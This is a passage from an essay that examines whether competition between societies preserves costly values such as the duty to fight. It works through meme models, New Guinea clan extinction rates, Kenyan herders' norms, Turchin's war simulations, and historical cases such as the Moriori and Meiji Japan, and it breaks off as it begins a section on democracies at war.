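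The gene-centred objection to group selection also applies to culture. Suppose someone on the north bank makes up a good joke about men who jump out of bed at every alarm, and people who find it funny stop taking the duty to answer alarms seriously. Each year, every adult hears the views of one other adult, chosen at random, and adopts the joke if that person has. If ten of the bank's thousand adults start out with it, 72% have it after seven years and 99% after nine. Competition could favour the duty only if the north bank conquered or converted the south before then.

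In the 1960s argument, free riders spread because they do better than their neighbours, but the joke could spread even if fines made every man who stayed in bed poorer and everyone who repeated it came to regret it. A value that is useful to both a society and its members can therefore disappear because a rival idea is easier to remember or more fun to pass on. A useless duty can likewise survive for centuries because people enjoy singing a song about it.

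### Ideas are not photocopied

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks this comparison with genes is wrong from the start. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), Sperber said that communication is "not a xerox machine". A listener uses his own beliefs to work out what the speaker probably meant. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argued that many similar versions of something can each be caused by an earlier one without being inherited from it. When laughter spreads around a room, for example, one person's laugh sets off another's, but nobody learns how to laugh from hearing it.

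People who retell Cinderella alter it freely, but they tend to keep the pumpkin coach because it is memorable. Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2018) say that the mental abilities people use to communicate are not generally geared towards accurate copying. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that selection is only one of several ways in which a population of ideas can change. Customs may also shift towards whatever people find easy to reconstruct.

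This makes it less likely that a joke will end a duty, since many people will laugh at it and turn out anyway. But the keepers could still lose the duty. If each generation has to work it out afresh, "turn out for anyone on this bank, even at harvest" may shrink to "defend your own family", which comes more naturally. Ordinary misunderstandings matter less, because selection can work without exact copying, as Sober's fruit flies suggest. Errors in the same direction are worse, because they push both banks towards the same easy idea until they no longer differ.

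### Competition between groups as a filter

Another reply to the meme argument is that societies with harmful ideas lose to societies without them. In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020), Markov and Markov simulated this with groups that hunt for a fixed supply of food and divide it in proportion to their hunting efforts. If there are 3,000 units of food, two groups with efforts of 2,000 and 4,000 get 1,000 and 2,000 units. A group that grows too large splits in two.

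The simulated people occasionally invent memes, and they learn memes from others in their group. Some memes improve hunting, which helps the whole group. Others help their holder take a bigger share of the group's food. Useless memes, such as some rituals, only use up food. Memes that are easier to learn or remember spread faster, all else being equal. Markov and Markov found that competition between groups could remove harmful traditions from the population, while selection between individuals could not.

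The simulation assumes most of what Pinker says is missing from history, including groups that split. Competition can weed out a harmful idea only if some groups stay free of it long enough to win, and the simulation leaves open whether they would. Peter Richerson, in another reply that Collins quotes, expects them to, because cultural differences tend to survive migration. That seems plausible for a duty backed by fines. But a joke about the duty can reach a neighboring group in an afternoon, and if both groups are soon laughing at the duty, no group that keeps it is left to win.

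### More believers or more children

Richerson explained cultural selection with the example of Polynesian canoes. In a passage that Wood quotes, he wrote that sailors with badly built canoes were less likely to leave "offspring or imitators". Having children and being imitated are different kinds of success. A person's biological fitness is the number of children they have. The cultural fitness of a value is the number of people in the next generation who hold it for each person who holds it now.

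Suppose that 500 people on a river keep the duty and have 750 children, because they live more safely, while 500 others who have dropped it have 500 children. If 40% of the keepers' children give up the duty and none of the droppers' children take it up, the next generation contains 450 keepers out of 1,250 people. The keepers' biological fitness is 1.5, against 1 for the droppers, but the cultural fitness of the duty is only 0.9. The share of people who keep the duty falls from 50% to 36%, even though the keepers had more children.

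A value can also spread when the people who hold it have no children. Dawkins's example in *The Selfish Gene* was celibacy, which could never spread through genes but can spread if priests persuade boys to become priests too. If a hundred monks have no children but recruit 120 novices, their biological fitness is zero and the cultural fitness of their vow is 1.2. The vow can keep spreading only while other people raise children who can be recruited.

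## How strong and how fast is selection between real cultures?

A value that depends on competition between societies survives only if rival societies without it disappear or convert faster than the people who hold it give it up. Anthropologists have tried to estimate the first of these rates in New Guinea, where small groups fought often and ethnographers recorded what happened to the losers.

### Clans that die out

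In a 1995 paper, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated that between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups went extinct in each 25-year generation among the New Guinea peoples they studied, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* takes a lower figure, 10%, from the same paper. Peter Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, describes the Mae Enga as one of their strongest cases. The ethnographer Mervin Meggitt had estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes, and Soltis and colleagues calculated from his data that 18% of Mae Enga clans went extinct per generation. According to Smith, they found that a trait would probably need more than 500 years to spread through conflict between groups.

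A simplified calculation shows why selection between cultures takes so long. Suppose that 10% of the clans in a valley keep the duty to turn out against raiders and 90% have dropped it. Each generation, some of the clans that dropped it die out, and the surviving clans of both kinds split to fill the empty land. The table shows how long the clans that keep the duty take to grow from 10% to 90% of the total.

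| Droppers' clans lost per generation | If keepers' clans never die out | If keepers' clans die out half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 years | 13,600 years |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 16.7% | 600 years | 1,150 years |
| 31.3% | 290 years | 540 years |

Even 600 years is too short an estimate, because it assumes that clans with the duty never lose their land through bad luck, a poor harvest or a stronger neighboring alliance.

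The calculation also assumes that a clan's habits die with it, which is doubtful. According to Turchin, a clan typically loses a war to a neighbour, and most of its members scatter and join other clans where they have relatives. If the clans are all the same size and nearly everyone survives, the Mae Enga rate means that in each generation about 18% of adults in the surviving clans grew up in a defeated one. Unless they quickly adopt their hosts' habits, each round of victories brings people who dropped the value into clans that keep it.

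Turchin asks why so much fighting in New Guinea never produced large states. Clans there belong to tribes, tribes to dialect groups, and dialect groups to language groups, and the larger the group, the more rarely it dies out. The island has more than a thousand languages, which could hardly have survived if whole peoples had often destroyed one another. So most wars were between clans that spoke the same language and presumably held much the same values. Turchin concludes that cultural group selection in New Guinea was very weak despite all the killing.

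He puts this down to mountains and thick forest. On the open grassland of the Eurasian steppe, Iranian-speaking peoples, then Turkic and Mongol nomads, then the Russians each spread across enormous distances and replaced most of the languages they met. The New Guinea rates may therefore be a poor guide to places where armies can move easily. The steppe peoples are known to have spread their languages, but this is weaker evidence that they also spread the values that helped them win.

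### How long a clan has to hold on

The same arithmetic applies to step 6, the requirement that the keepers win before the value decays. Suppose droppers' clans die out at the median rate of 16.7% per generation and keepers' clans never die out, but some keepers' clans lose the duty through internal change. If 5% of them lose it each generation, keepers settle at 70% of all clans; if 10% do, they settle at 40%. At 16.7% or more, the duty disappears from the valley.

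In general, the share of clans that keep the duty settles at 1 − *m*/*d*, where *m* is the fraction of these clans that lose the duty each generation and *d* is the fraction of the other clans that die out each generation. Competition at this rate can therefore preserve the duty only if clans keep it for more than about six generations on average, or 150 years. This assumes the most favourable case, in which clans that keep the duty never lose a war. If they die out half as often as the others, they have to keep it for about twelve generations.

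Fines and shaming might preserve a duty for that long. The New Guinea figures can't show whether this happens, because they record clans dying out, not changes of mind within clans.

### How much neighbouring peoples differ

Frequent clan extinction does little to change which values survive if the clans that die out hold the same values as the clans that replace them. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. They found that F_ST, the share of variation between groups, was about ten times higher for culture than for genes.

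Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, compared this result with several later measurements and added their own from northern Kenya. A norm that is a pure sacrifice spreads only if F_ST is greater than its cost divided by its benefit to the group, so each measurement of F_ST gives the minimum benefit, relative to its cost, that such a norm needs to spread.

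| Groups compared | F_ST | Benefit must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, 27 adjacent peoples in one Congolese province (highest value) | 0.002 | 500 times the cost |
| Norms, clans or territorial sections of one Kenyan people | 0.002 to 0.058 | 500 to 17 times the cost |
| Norms, different Kenyan peoples | 0.087 to 0.215 | 11 to 5 times the cost |
| Survey answers, different countries | 0.10 to 0.20 | 10 to 5 times the cost |

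Cultural differences between peoples therefore give group selection far more variation to act on than genetic differences do. Boyd and Richerson have argued this since the 1980s, and the evidence clearly supports them on this point.

In Kenya, clans of the same people hardly differ in their norms, and the groups that destroyed each other in New Guinea were mostly clans. If New Guinea clans were about as alike as Kenyan ones, the groups that died out most often were the ones that differed least, and selection would be slower than the table of clan deaths suggests. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured both clan deaths and differences in norms in one place.

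In surveys of modern countries, an F_ST of 0.20 means that 80% of the variation in people's answers lies within countries, so a country said to hold a value usually contains many people who do not. The study that gave the range of 0.10 to 0.20 also found values of up to 0.12 between parts of a single country.

### Four herding peoples in Kenya

Handley and Mathew studied whether competition between groups had shaped the norms of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats on neighbouring areas of dry savanna. These peoples compete for pasture and water, and sometimes raid each other for livestock, killing people and driving the losers off good land.

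The study's prediction comes from an argument about cattle theft. Suppose one population forbids stealing from anybody who follows its rules, and another forbids only stealing from relatives. Members of the second population keep robbing one another, so it should shrink, lose people to its neighbours, or end up copying them. Nobody in it can fix this alone, because a man who stops stealing while the others continue gets poorer. Over time, the surviving norms should require people to help those who share their culture, but not outsiders. People should therefore be less willing to cooperate with strangers the more their cultures differ.

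Handley and Mathew measured the differences by asking 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about how to behave, covering cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life, and customs that mark group membership. They then told respondents 16 short stories in which somebody could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing the stranger's animals, and asked whether what the character did was right. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan of the same ethnic group, or another ethnic group, depending on the version.

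Respondents were much less likely to approve of cooperating with a stranger from a culturally distant group. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance of approval. Geographical distance made no clear difference after controlling for culture. When Handley and Mathew split the 49 norms by subject, differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, which is roughly what one would expect if selection had happened through war.

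They also argue that rival explanations don't fit the evidence well. If people treated strangers like the neighbours they know, distance should have affected whom they cooperated with. If people arrived at norms by working out what is good for them, peace between these peoples should be normal. In one part of Turkana country, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate treaties, yet the prevailing norms encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana.

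The raiding norms are the strongest part of the case. The statistical evidence is weaker because it relies on few comparisons. The analysis assigned the same F_ST, an average over all six pairs of peoples, to nearly everyone who heard about a stranger from another people. The data therefore mainly contrast strangers from one's own people with strangers from elsewhere, and there are many reasons to favour one's own. Cultural and geographical distance are also highly correlated (0.93). Handley and Mathew answer that raiding norms correlate least with geographical distance (0.63) and still predict cooperation best, which helps but does not fully separate the effects of culture and geography.

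Cooperation may produce similarity as well as result from it, because peoples who cooperate trade, intermarry and pick up each other's habits.

Contrary to the prediction, the Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, even though the other clan is culturally closer to them. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on the friendship of the larger Samburu. They suggest that deliberation among elders, the process Smith saw in the fishing village of Alanya, may have shaped the norm. If so, deliberation outweighed cultural similarity in a region where competition between groups is intense.

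The study recorded what people said was right only once, between 2015 and 2016. It did not track whether groups grew, shrank or converted, so it cannot show how fast selection works. Handley and Mathew add that they cannot tell whether group selection shaped these norms directly, or shaped human psychology long ago, which then led people to create the norms.

### The Nuer and the Dinka

Researchers looking for a real example of one group expanding usually cite the Nuer and the Dinka, two neighbouring herding peoples in what is now South Sudan. The Nuer took over a great deal of Dinka land in the nineteenth century. Smith calls this a canonical case of cultural group selection and gives the usual explanation, that the Nuer were better organised for conflict between groups.

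Some of the Dinka died in the fighting, but many joined the Nuer. Smith thinks that conquests throughout history have probably mixed killing with absorption. A Dinka family that became Nuer and prospered would count as a loss for Dinka culture, though it might have just as many descendants.

The mixture makes the case harder to use as evidence about values. The case supports step 4 of the claim, that an advantage displaces rivals, about as well as any single case could, but it is much less clear what the advantage was. Smith notes that knowing that one group beat another does not show how it won, and "better organised" could refer to a feeling of loyalty, a kinship rule that brought more men to a fight, or a habit of appointing good leaders. The Dinka who joined could have taken on Nuer names and marriage customs without whatever made the Nuer win.

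It is also only one expansion, and people remember it partly because it was so lopsided. A fair test would include border wars between similar peoples in which neither side gained much.

### Communes that asked a lot of their members

A larger sample comes from nineteenth-century American communes, whose members worked together and lived by common rules. A commune could survive only if its members did their share of the work, so communes offer a small-scale test of whether demanding values hold a group together. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected historical records on 83 of them, counted the restrictions and rituals each imposed, and compared how long they lasted.

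Sosis and Bressler were testing the theory that demanding requirements work as a signal of commitment. Somebody who gives up alcohol or sits through long services every day is probably committed, and people who only want the benefits of membership will go elsewhere. In general, the more demanding communes lasted longer, but this was true only of religious communes, not secular ones, so hardship alone was evidently not enough. Sosis and Bressler concluded that their results supported some aspects of the theory and suggested extending it to cover other features of ritual and belief.

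Undemanding religious communes closed while demanding ones carried on, which is competition of a kind. But strict rules may not be why the demanding ones lasted. A commune that survives for decades has more time to accumulate rules, and people who accept strict rules may be easier to live with anyway. Also, if a strict commune lasts for 60 years and founds no others, its values are no more common at the end than at the beginning. And when a commune closed, its members could go home, unlike the people of a conquered village.

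### The case made in 2016, and its critics

Richerson and colleagues drew this kind of evidence together in 2016. They argued that human groups compete, that learned differences affect which groups succeed, and that some cultural traits persist over time. They did not deny that people favour relatives and look after their reputations, but they doubted that such motives were "sufficient to explain the large-scale cooperation in human societies".

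Their evidence included business firms as well as tribes. Firms can fail within a few years, so selection between them can be quick. Handley and Mathew think the most direct support for the theory also comes from firms, in a study where stronger competition between companies caused people inside them to cooperate more. Smith replies that firms are a special case, because a company's culture can die out without much harm to its members. When a company goes bankrupt, its employees get jobs elsewhere and probably have as many children as they would have had otherwise.

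Smith also objects that customs important to survival may not last. Researchers can test how faithfully societies pass on a custom by checking whether peoples descended from a common ancestor still share it. Languages show strong signs of descent and many other cultural traits show some, but food sharing shows very little. Smith suggests that people adjust food sharing to local conditions because it matters so much to their survival, whereas customs with little effect on survival can pass unchanged from parents to children for centuries.

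Selection between groups requires traits that make a practical difference and also stay the same for a long time. If Smith is right, people are quickest to change the traits that make the most practical difference, which is a problem for the argument that societies that keep a value can outcompete those that drop it.

Handley and Mathew, who support the theory, wrote in 2020 that it "has not been rigorously tested" and that most of the evidence for it was indirect. That evidence consisted of historical examples that fit, arguments that the necessary conditions exist, and institutions that look useful to the groups that have them.

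*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of gangs of fishers who share lobster grounds, sets out what better evidence would require. Researchers have to show that groups differ in some institution or average behaviour, and that these differences spread unequally from group to group. Direct evidence of people learning from one another is rare outside the laboratory, so researchers have to rely instead on records of which groups adopted a trait and when.

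The same study gives radios and bookkeeping as examples. If one gang starts using radios, its neighbours can see the antennas on its boats and start using radios too. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, so they may never copy it. It could still become common if gangs without it tended to fail while gangs with it grew or multiplied.

Something similar is probably true of societies. Rivals may copy a muster roll, a fine or a new kind of spear within a few years, but they cannot easily see what makes people willing to turn out and fight. If that willingness matters, it has to spread slowly, through the growth and death of whole groups.

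### Centuries against decades

Opinion surveys show how fast values can change within a society. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. The change took 63 years and involved no conquest, mass migration or replacement of one society by another. At the median New Guinea rate, and with the most favourable assumptions, competition between clans would need about 800 years to raise a norm from 4% of clans to 94%.

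That shift is unusually large, and some attitudes barely change over the same two generations. But much slower change can still outpace selection between groups. At the median New Guinea rate, losing a value once every 150 years is enough to do so.

Smith contrasts the 500-year estimate with the foragers whose cooperative habits can change within a generation. He accepts that copying successful groups and moving to them both work faster than that estimate, but he thinks they are unlikely to explain how quickly and closely people fit their cooperation to local conditions.

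A defender of the claim could reply that fast change does not always erase the differences between societies. If every country along a border becomes a little less dutiful each decade, the most dutiful one may remain so throughout and win whatever contests occur. This seems right, so the warning that societies dropping a value will lose can still hold, but the value fades in the winning country too.

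So step 6 looks weak for any value that can spread only when whole societies die out. It is stronger where people enforce the value strictly enough to keep it for centuries, or where the contest is short. If the north bank conquers the south in a single summer, its people have no time to forget the duty before they win. But better boats, richer allies or newer weapons can also decide a war that short, and either side could have those whatever it believes about duty.

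## Do the values of the side with better weapons win?

Studying thousands of years of wars together is one way to separate the effect of a value from that of better boats or weapons. If a value helps societies win, societies that hold it should become more common where fighting is fiercest.

### Three thousand years of simulated war

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, built a simulation on the idea that warfare spread "ultrasocial traits", meaning norms and institutions that hold very large societies together but are costly to the smaller groups inside them. Their examples include professional bureaucracies, formal schooling, religions that anyone can join, and trust in people from other ethnic groups. Trust is the closest of these to a value, and it has a free-rider problem, since a group that cooperates only with its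 own members can benefit from other people's trust without returning it.

The simulation runs from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE on a map of Africa, Europe and Asia, cut into squares 100 kilometres across.

1. Every square with farming starts as an independent state.
2. Each community has or lacks each ultrasocial trait. It can gain one by chance, but is much more likely to lose one.
3. Communities beside the Eurasian steppe start with military technology, which gradually spreads to other squares.
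4. States attack their neighbours. A state's power depends on its size and on the average number of ultrasocial traits in its communities.
5. After a defeat, the people of a captured square may take on the winner's traits. This happens more often where military technology has spread and less often in mountains, which are also easier to defend.

If a community were 20 times as likely to lose a trait as to gain it, only about one community in 21 would have the trait at any given time without war. Conquest can raise that share, because states with more such traits win more often and pass their traits on to the communities they conquer.

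Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation's results with historical maps showing which farming squares lay inside a state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variance in the maps. Its large states appeared first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and north China, and much later in northern Europe, Japan and sub-Saharan Africa, as they did in history. Without the effect of military technology, the simulation accounted for only 16% of the variance, and it also matched the maps poorly when the technology started in random places.

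This is good evidence that large states grew up where horse warfare arrived early. It is much weaker evidence about values, because the maps record the size of states, not whether their people trusted one another. Steps 3 and 5 of the claim, that the value yields power and spreads with the winner, are assumptions here, because Turchin and colleagues wrote the simulation's rules so that the traits help states win and the conquered copy their conquerors. Under those rules, conquerors never pick up the habits of the people they conquer.

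### Would any source of power do?

Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, objected that nothing in the simulation ties the traits to cooperation. The traits could stand for any assets or knowledge that make a region powerful, and "warfare" could stand for any way of gaining territory, including migration. Thomas compared this to a model of business in which the firm with more "intellectual capital" tends to buy its rival. The label "intellectual capital" is meaningless there unless the model treats it differently from cash.

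Thomas also objected that the model has all five military technologies start spreading at once in 1500 BCE, though real inventions came in waves. It uses elevation to measure how easy land is to defend, so even a high, flat plateau counts as defensible. And in the Near East of the late Bronze Age, chariots seem to have spread mainly because elites wanted them for prestige. Thomas suggested comparing the model with a simpler simulation, in which social complexity just spreads outward from the early river civilisations along trade routes and good farmland.

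In *How Do You Fit an Elephant?*, Turchin replied that ultrasocial traits, unlike a good climate, have disadvantages. Trust spares Danes the expense of guards and barbed wire, but it can easily collapse because gangs can exploit it. He granted that any model has many interpretations, and challenged Thomas to build a model that fits better. In another post, he added that simulating history with only agriculture and geography produces a result very unlike real history.

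That answer deals with climate but not with assets such as a full treasury or a good stock of warhorses, which also make a state strong and can vanish in a few bad years. The simulation represents the burden of a trait only as a high chance of losing it, so much the same rules could describe these assets.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) provides a more serious rival, a simulation in which states do not differ in their values. Farmers feed a small class of warriors, and a state annexes a region when it can bring 20% more warriors there than the current owner can. When a state can no longer expand, its warriors keep multiplying until they fight over what the farmers produce, and the state splits in civil war. An earlier version of the simulation accounted for 60% of the variance, nearly as much as the 65% of the 2013 simulation. The pattern on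 the map can therefore arise among states with identical values.

Bennett's work allows cooperation some role. In the newer version, states become better at supplying distant armies as the nomad threat grows, and Bennett takes from Turchin the idea that fear of nomads made farming peoples more united. But a state can also improve its supply lines by seizing more mules, which doesn't require its people to be more united.

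### Iron and horses

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) later tested rival explanations on historical records instead of a simulated map. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, they used Seshat, a database covering 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, to measure each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and the sophistication of its government. They then tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes to see which best predicted these measures a century later.

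The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor. The variety of weapons and armour also mattered, as did the productivity of farming and how long ago it began. Trade, irrigation and class divisions had no consistent effect. Belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, the factor closest to a shared moral value, had no consistent effect either.

For size, the best equation is

size next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × size − 0.04 × size² + 0.10 × farm yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

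Size combines population, territory and the largest town, and each extra unit means a tenfold increase. Suppose a region has farmed for 5,000 years and harvests two tonnes per hectare. Without iron or cavalry (a score of 0), its states would settle at a size of about 5.3. With both (a score of 2), they would settle at about 6.5, which is roughly 15 times larger. They would make about three quarters of the rise from 5.3 to 6.5 in four centuries. In the major regions of Eurasia, the first very large empires did appear three or four centuries after cavalry.

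A society's size or government did little to determine which weapons it had. Stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, which then spread. Hawaii is a smaller example. At least four chiefdoms ruled the islands when Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Soon after Western arms became available, one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to unify the archipelago. His rivals on the other islands shared most of his culture.

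*Peter Turchin's new book*, from the Complexity Science Hub, presents the 2022 result as evidence that selection between cultures was the major driver of the growth of societies, while calling the theory controversial. The result fits that theory, since war may have weeded out badly run states. But the test can't distinguish this from the possibility that rulers conquered large territories on horseback and then needed officials to run them.

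The quality of the data is also in dispute. In *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended the Seshat database against critics who objected to how research assistants and experts had gathered and checked the data for an earlier study. Few studies provide an independent check. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity draw on Seshat. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* uses a separate database of chiefdoms and concludes that states formed in varied ways. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, Scheidel (2026) is sympathetic to Turchin's project but finds the Inca expansion hard to explain within it, because the Incas built an enormous empire without horses and he doubts that llamas made up for them.

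### How much choice does rivalry leave?

The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term military–economic adaptationism for his general explanation of why weapons and wealth might shape societies so strongly. People in a workshop or town can shape a technology to suit their own purposes, but their society competes with others. If its tools and ways of organising leave it weak, it may lose land or trade, or its leaders may see the danger and imitate their rivals. Across continents and over centuries, this competition narrows the range of ways societies can live, even if nobody wanted the result.

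Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that most modern states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, and that they adopt it faster when they fear attack or coercion by other states.

Dafoe's argument supports step 4, that an advantage displaces rivals or makes them imitate it, but it gives no special protection to old values. Competition may eliminate values that make a society weak, as Schmookler feared. If mercy is one of them, we might expect peoples who expand by conquest to be crueller in war than others. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, looked for this pattern in 73 societies and found no strong relationship between territorial expansion and indiscriminate killing. This doesn't show that mercy has no military disadvantage, but war does not seem to have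 eliminated it.

### The Moriori

The clearest case for the claim comes from the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori, a Polynesian people, settled there about five hundred years ago. According to their traditions, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua ended a period of feuding by forbidding killing. Men could still fight with staffs, but they had to stop at first blood. The law seems to have held for centuries.

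In late 1835 a ship brought about 900 Māori from two New Zealand tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to the Chatham Islands, where roughly 1,700 Moriori lived. The newcomers were armed with muskets, clubs and axes. The Moriori met in council to decide how to respond. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders held to Nunuku's law, which forbade killing, and the Moriori decided to offer peace. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after decades of slavery and disease, only 101 were still alive.

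The Moriori had dropped the duty to fight, and neighbours who had kept it invaded and dispossessed them. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond wrote that organised resistance could have beaten the invaders, because the Moriori outnumbered them two to one.

The Moriori might have repelled the 1835 invasion of the Chathams if they had kept a warrior tradition, but the invaders' muskets matter at least as much as the numbers on each side. In the preceding decades, Māori tribes that had acquired muskets attacked tribes that had few or none, and killed or enslaved thousands of people. The victims valued courage and revenge as highly as their attackers did. The invaders of the Chathams had themselves left Taranaki, on the North Island, under pressure from better-armed enemies. Moriori with a warrior tradition but no guns might well have met the same fate, perhaps after killing more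 of the invaders. Even a victory would have kept them independent for only a few years, since Britain annexed the islands in 1842.

The invaders' guns made some kind of defeat likely, and the Moriori law against killing probably made it quicker and more complete. For centuries the law had not endangered the Moriori, because they were too isolated for anyone to exploit it, and it may have saved a small population from ruinous feuds.

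The winners' values did not become firmly established on the islands either. Most of the conquerors went back to Taranaki in the late 1860s. In 1881 the people of Parihaka, a Māori village in Taranaki that had chosen non-violence under its own prophets, met government troops with food and singing children. Moriori descendants still honour Nunuku's law.

### Copying the weapons

When American warships forced their way into Japanese harbours in 1853, Japan could not resist them. Two of its strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought Western navies in the 1860s and lost. They then bought modern weapons and in 1868 led the overthrow of the shogun, the military ruler. The new Meiji government introduced conscription and hired French, German and British officers as instructors. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

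Japan acquired Western weapons without adopting the religion of the countries it copied, and it took on only some of their politics. A popular slogan called for "Japanese spirit, Western techniques". In 1890 an imperial decree on education told schoolchildren to honour their parents and, in an emergency, to offer themselves for the state. Even if Western values had helped to produce Western guns, Japan showed that another country could have the guns while teaching its children different values.

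Copying still forced painful changes at home. The government abolished the domains, stopped paying the samurai and forbade them to wear swords in public. In 1877 thousands of samurai from Satsuma, who had kept the old warrior values most strictly, rebelled, and an army of mostly conscripted commoners with rifles crushed them.

Buying weapons is not always enough to win. China also had modern warships in 1894, some of them larger than any of Japan's, but it lost. Training, supply and honest administration probably made much of the difference, and these are the kind of advantage Turchin's theory describes. But Japan had copied much of this from abroad too, in one generation.

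### Giving up the gun

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese craftsmen were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the country then gave them up. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, restricted gunmaking, and samurai went back to the sword, which they thought more honourable. On Perrin's account, a society dropped its most effective weapon and lived in peace for more than two centuries.

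Historians have since cast doubt on much of this account. The shogun and the domains kept their guns in storage, and David Howell and others have shown that villagers owned large numbers of firearms, which they used to scare wild boar away from crops. Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them, because it had no major wars to fight after 1638. The samurai's love of swords may have been more a result of this peace than a cause of Japan's falling behind in weapons.

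Japan let its military technology stand still for two centuries and suffered no harm from this until American warships arrived in 1853. The sea had protected it, and no nearby power had wanted to invade. Japan was then suddenly at a disadvantage, but unlike the Moriori, it was large and organised enough to catch up. Societies that drop a value can be outcompeted only if a rival can reach them, which may not happen for a very long time.

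### Conquerors who changed

The Manchus conquered China, taking Beijing in 1644. Their emperors believed that riding, archery and plain living had made the conquest possible, and urged their people to keep them up. But the Manchus and their allied troops were a tiny minority among well over a hundred million Chinese, and they governed through Chinese officials chosen by examinations on the Confucian classics. In the eighteenth century the Qianlong emperor complained that Manchu soldiers could no longer shoot properly or speak their own language. By the 1850s the dynasty had to rely on newly raised Chinese armies to put down the Taiping rebellion.

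Historians such as Mark Elliott warn against saying that the Manchus simply became Chinese. The Manchus kept a separate legal status and a strong sense of who they were until the dynasty fell in 1912. They also forced Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear a pigtail, on pain of death. Still, the values the emperors credited with the victory faded among the Manchus, and the Chinese didn't adopt them.

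Mongol armies destroyed the caliphate in Baghdad in 1258. Within forty years the Mongol ruler of Iran had converted to Islam, the religion of the people his family had conquered.

The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun, who according to Scheidel plays a prominent role in Turchin's thinking, based a theory on such reversals. Hard living in the desert gives a tribe strong solidarity, which lets it conquer a rich city. The conquerors' grandchildren grow up in comfort and lose that solidarity, and after about three generations of forty years each, another tribe replaces them. On this theory, step 3 holds every time and step 5 fails every time.

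Conquest has also spread the winners' culture widely. Egypt became mostly Muslim and Arabic-speaking after the Arab conquest, and Mexico became Catholic after the Spanish one. Faith probably helped to hold the Arab armies together, so that case fits the claim fairly well. The Spanish victory in Mexico owed much to steel, Indigenous allies and smallpox, and Catholicism arrived with the victors. As with the Nuer and the Dinka, we can't tell which of the winners' habits mattered just from knowing who won.

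### Allies and strong ground

Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and wrote the ban into its constitution the next year. In 1955 exiles invaded from Nicaragua with the Nicaraguan government's help. The Organization of American States sent observers and condemned the attack, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. The invasion collapsed, and Costa Rica still has no army.

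This was arguably a kind of free riding, since Costa Rica's safety depended on countries that kept their armed forces. If every country in the region had given theirs up, Costa Rica would have had nobody to call on. But the arrangement worked for a single society, and Costa Ricans spent the money they saved on other things.

Defenders also have an advantage. A military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of assault. By that rule, the north bank's 300 could overrun the south bank's 80, but not if the south could muster more than 100. A society can therefore lose much of its willingness to fight before a neighbour can overrun it.

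In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal found that states often disappeared through violence before 1945 but almost never did afterwards. She attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest, so states may lose some of that protection if the norm weakens.

### Soldiers who had no choice

Pinker argues that most soldiers fight because others force or pay them, and there are large-scale examples of this. The rulers of medieval Egypt bought boys from the steppe as slaves and trained them as cavalry. These soldiers, the Mamluks, eventually seized power, and in 1260 they defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. In July 1942 Stalin ordered units behind the front to shoot Soviet soldiers who fled. Soviet military courts sentenced more than 150,000 of their own men to death during the war, which the Soviet Union won. Many Soviet soldiers also fought out of love of country or hatred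 of the invader, so nobody can say how much the threat added.

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020), a study of some 250 wars since 1800, found that armies fought worse when their states treated some ethnic groups as second-class. Their soldiers deserted more, and their commanders more often turned guns on their own men. Valuing equal treatment may therefore make a state more powerful, though an army weakened by unequal treatment can still win if it is big enough.

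### Do democracies win more wars?

Democracy is easier to measure across centuries than courage or loyalty, and political scientists have argued for years about whether it helps countries win wars. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam counted victories in wars between states since 1816, leaving out draws.

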